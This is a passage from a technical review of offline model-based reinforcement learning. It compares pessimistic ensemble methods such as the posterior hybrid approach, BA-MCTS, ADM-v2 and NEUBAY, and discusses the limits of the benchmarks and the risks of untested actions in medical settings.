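Other recent methods treat an ensemble as a posterior but add some pessimism. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) draws $N$ models and, for each state and action, keeps the $k$ with the lowest expected future value $q_i$. It then averages these values with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$. If the three lowest values are 5, 7 and 8 and $\lambda=2$, the weights are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the result is 5.9. The worst case would give 5, and a plain average of the three would give 6.7. The agent becomes less cautious as $k$ grows and more cautious as $N$ grows.

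They also regularise the policy updates by keeping each new policy close to a slowly changing reference policy. They prove that the updates steadily improve the policy under their cautious objective, and they report leading results on D4RL and on tests with added randomness, using the same settings for every task.

Lin and colleagues describe the weights as a posterior belief, but the weights depend on how bad the predicted outcomes are, whereas Bayes' rule would weight models by how well they fit the data. The method is closer to applying CVaR at every step. Its policy has no memory, so it cannot learn from what it observes after deployment. Their proof that the predicted return is a lower bound on the true return, up to a small error, requires the ensemble to almost certainly contain the true dynamics, which is a strong assumption for a finite set of neural networks.

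Ni and colleagues discuss two other methods from 2026 that combine these ideas. BA-MCTS uses a Bayesian tree search to improve the policy but keeps an uncertainty penalty. ADM-v2 simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps, also with a penalty. In ADM-v2's tests, very long simulations helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak. This supports NEUBAY's choice to stop a simulation once the models disagree too much.

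### What the benchmarks leave open

These benchmarks do not test the main advantage of robust planning, which is that a cautious policy's guaranteed return should hold even in the worst plausible environment. Each dataset comes with one true environment, which nobody chose to be difficult, so the scores measure only performance under ordinary conditions.

The results also rely on information that a real user would lack, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice in the field, but with real patients or machines it would require the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing settings by performance under the learned posterior instead, an approach that Fellows and coauthors explored in 2025 and that would work only as well as the posterior itself.

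A standard benchmark score also doesn't measure whether a policy improves with experience. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose scoring agents over several consecutive episodes in the same environment, including environments that have changed since the data were collected. They argue that strong caution makes it harder to keep learning after deployment, because an action that the policy almost never takes is hard to rediscover. They accept that some caution may still be necessary, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

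Untested actions are riskier in medicine than in robot simulations, because a patient harmed by an untried dose may not recover, while a simulated robot that falls can start again in the next episode. An ensemble gives its least reliable probabilities for actions that are missing from the data. If none of the 100 networks predicts a fatal reaction, the agent treats that reaction as impossible. The NEUBAY paper suggests bringing back the penalty for safety-critical uses. But a penalty based on disagreement is small when all the networks make the same mistake, so it may not stop the agent from trying a harmful dose. A rule that allows only actions from the dataset does not depend on the networks' agreement, but it also rules out any better treatment that nobody has tried.
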